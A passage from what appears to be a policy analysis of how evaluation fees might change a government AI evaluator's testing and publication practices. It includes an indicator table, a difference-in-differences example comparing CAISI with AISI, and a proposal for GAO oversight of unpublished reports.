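| What to record | Change that would suggest a fee effect | Another possible cause |
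|---|---|---|
| Tests and staff hours for each risk | Staff move from slow research to tests that earn money | A new risk becomes urgent |
| Hours per test | Tests get longer under hourly billing, or shorter under a fixed charge | Better tools or harder models |
| Days from access to report | Many tests finish just before the deadline | Releases come in groups |
| Retests that no developer ordered | They become rarer under a per-test charge | Developers release fewer updates |
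| Reports unpublished after six months | The share rises, especially for bad results or large payers | Security concerns or political orders |

The hour counts should include time spent building tests and investigating incidents. If the evaluator recorded only billable work, the data would not show a decline in other work.

AISI could serve as a comparison if CAISI began charging and AISI didn't. A researcher could estimate the effect as:

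effect = (CAISI after − CAISI before) − (AISI after − AISI before)

Suppose tests of AI agents fell from 30% to 20% of CAISI's staff hours, and from 30% to 27% of AISI's. The estimated effect of the fee would be −10 − (−3) = −7 percentage points. This assumes that the two bodies would have changed in the same way without the fee, which is doubtful after CAISI's political troubles in 2026.

The small number of reports would also make a fee's effect on publication hard to detect. If CAISI published 16 of 20 reports in the year before a fee and 12 of 20 in the year after, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in seven. Researchers would probably need several years of data, and even then only a few companies would be paying.

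They would also need to know what the unpublished reports contained. A fall from 16 to 12 would be worrying if the missing reports were all about dangerous models from the largest payer, but much less so if they repeated earlier results. The Government Accountability Office could read all the reports in confidence and publish the number of adverse findings still unpublished, how long each had been withheld, and who had asked for the delay.
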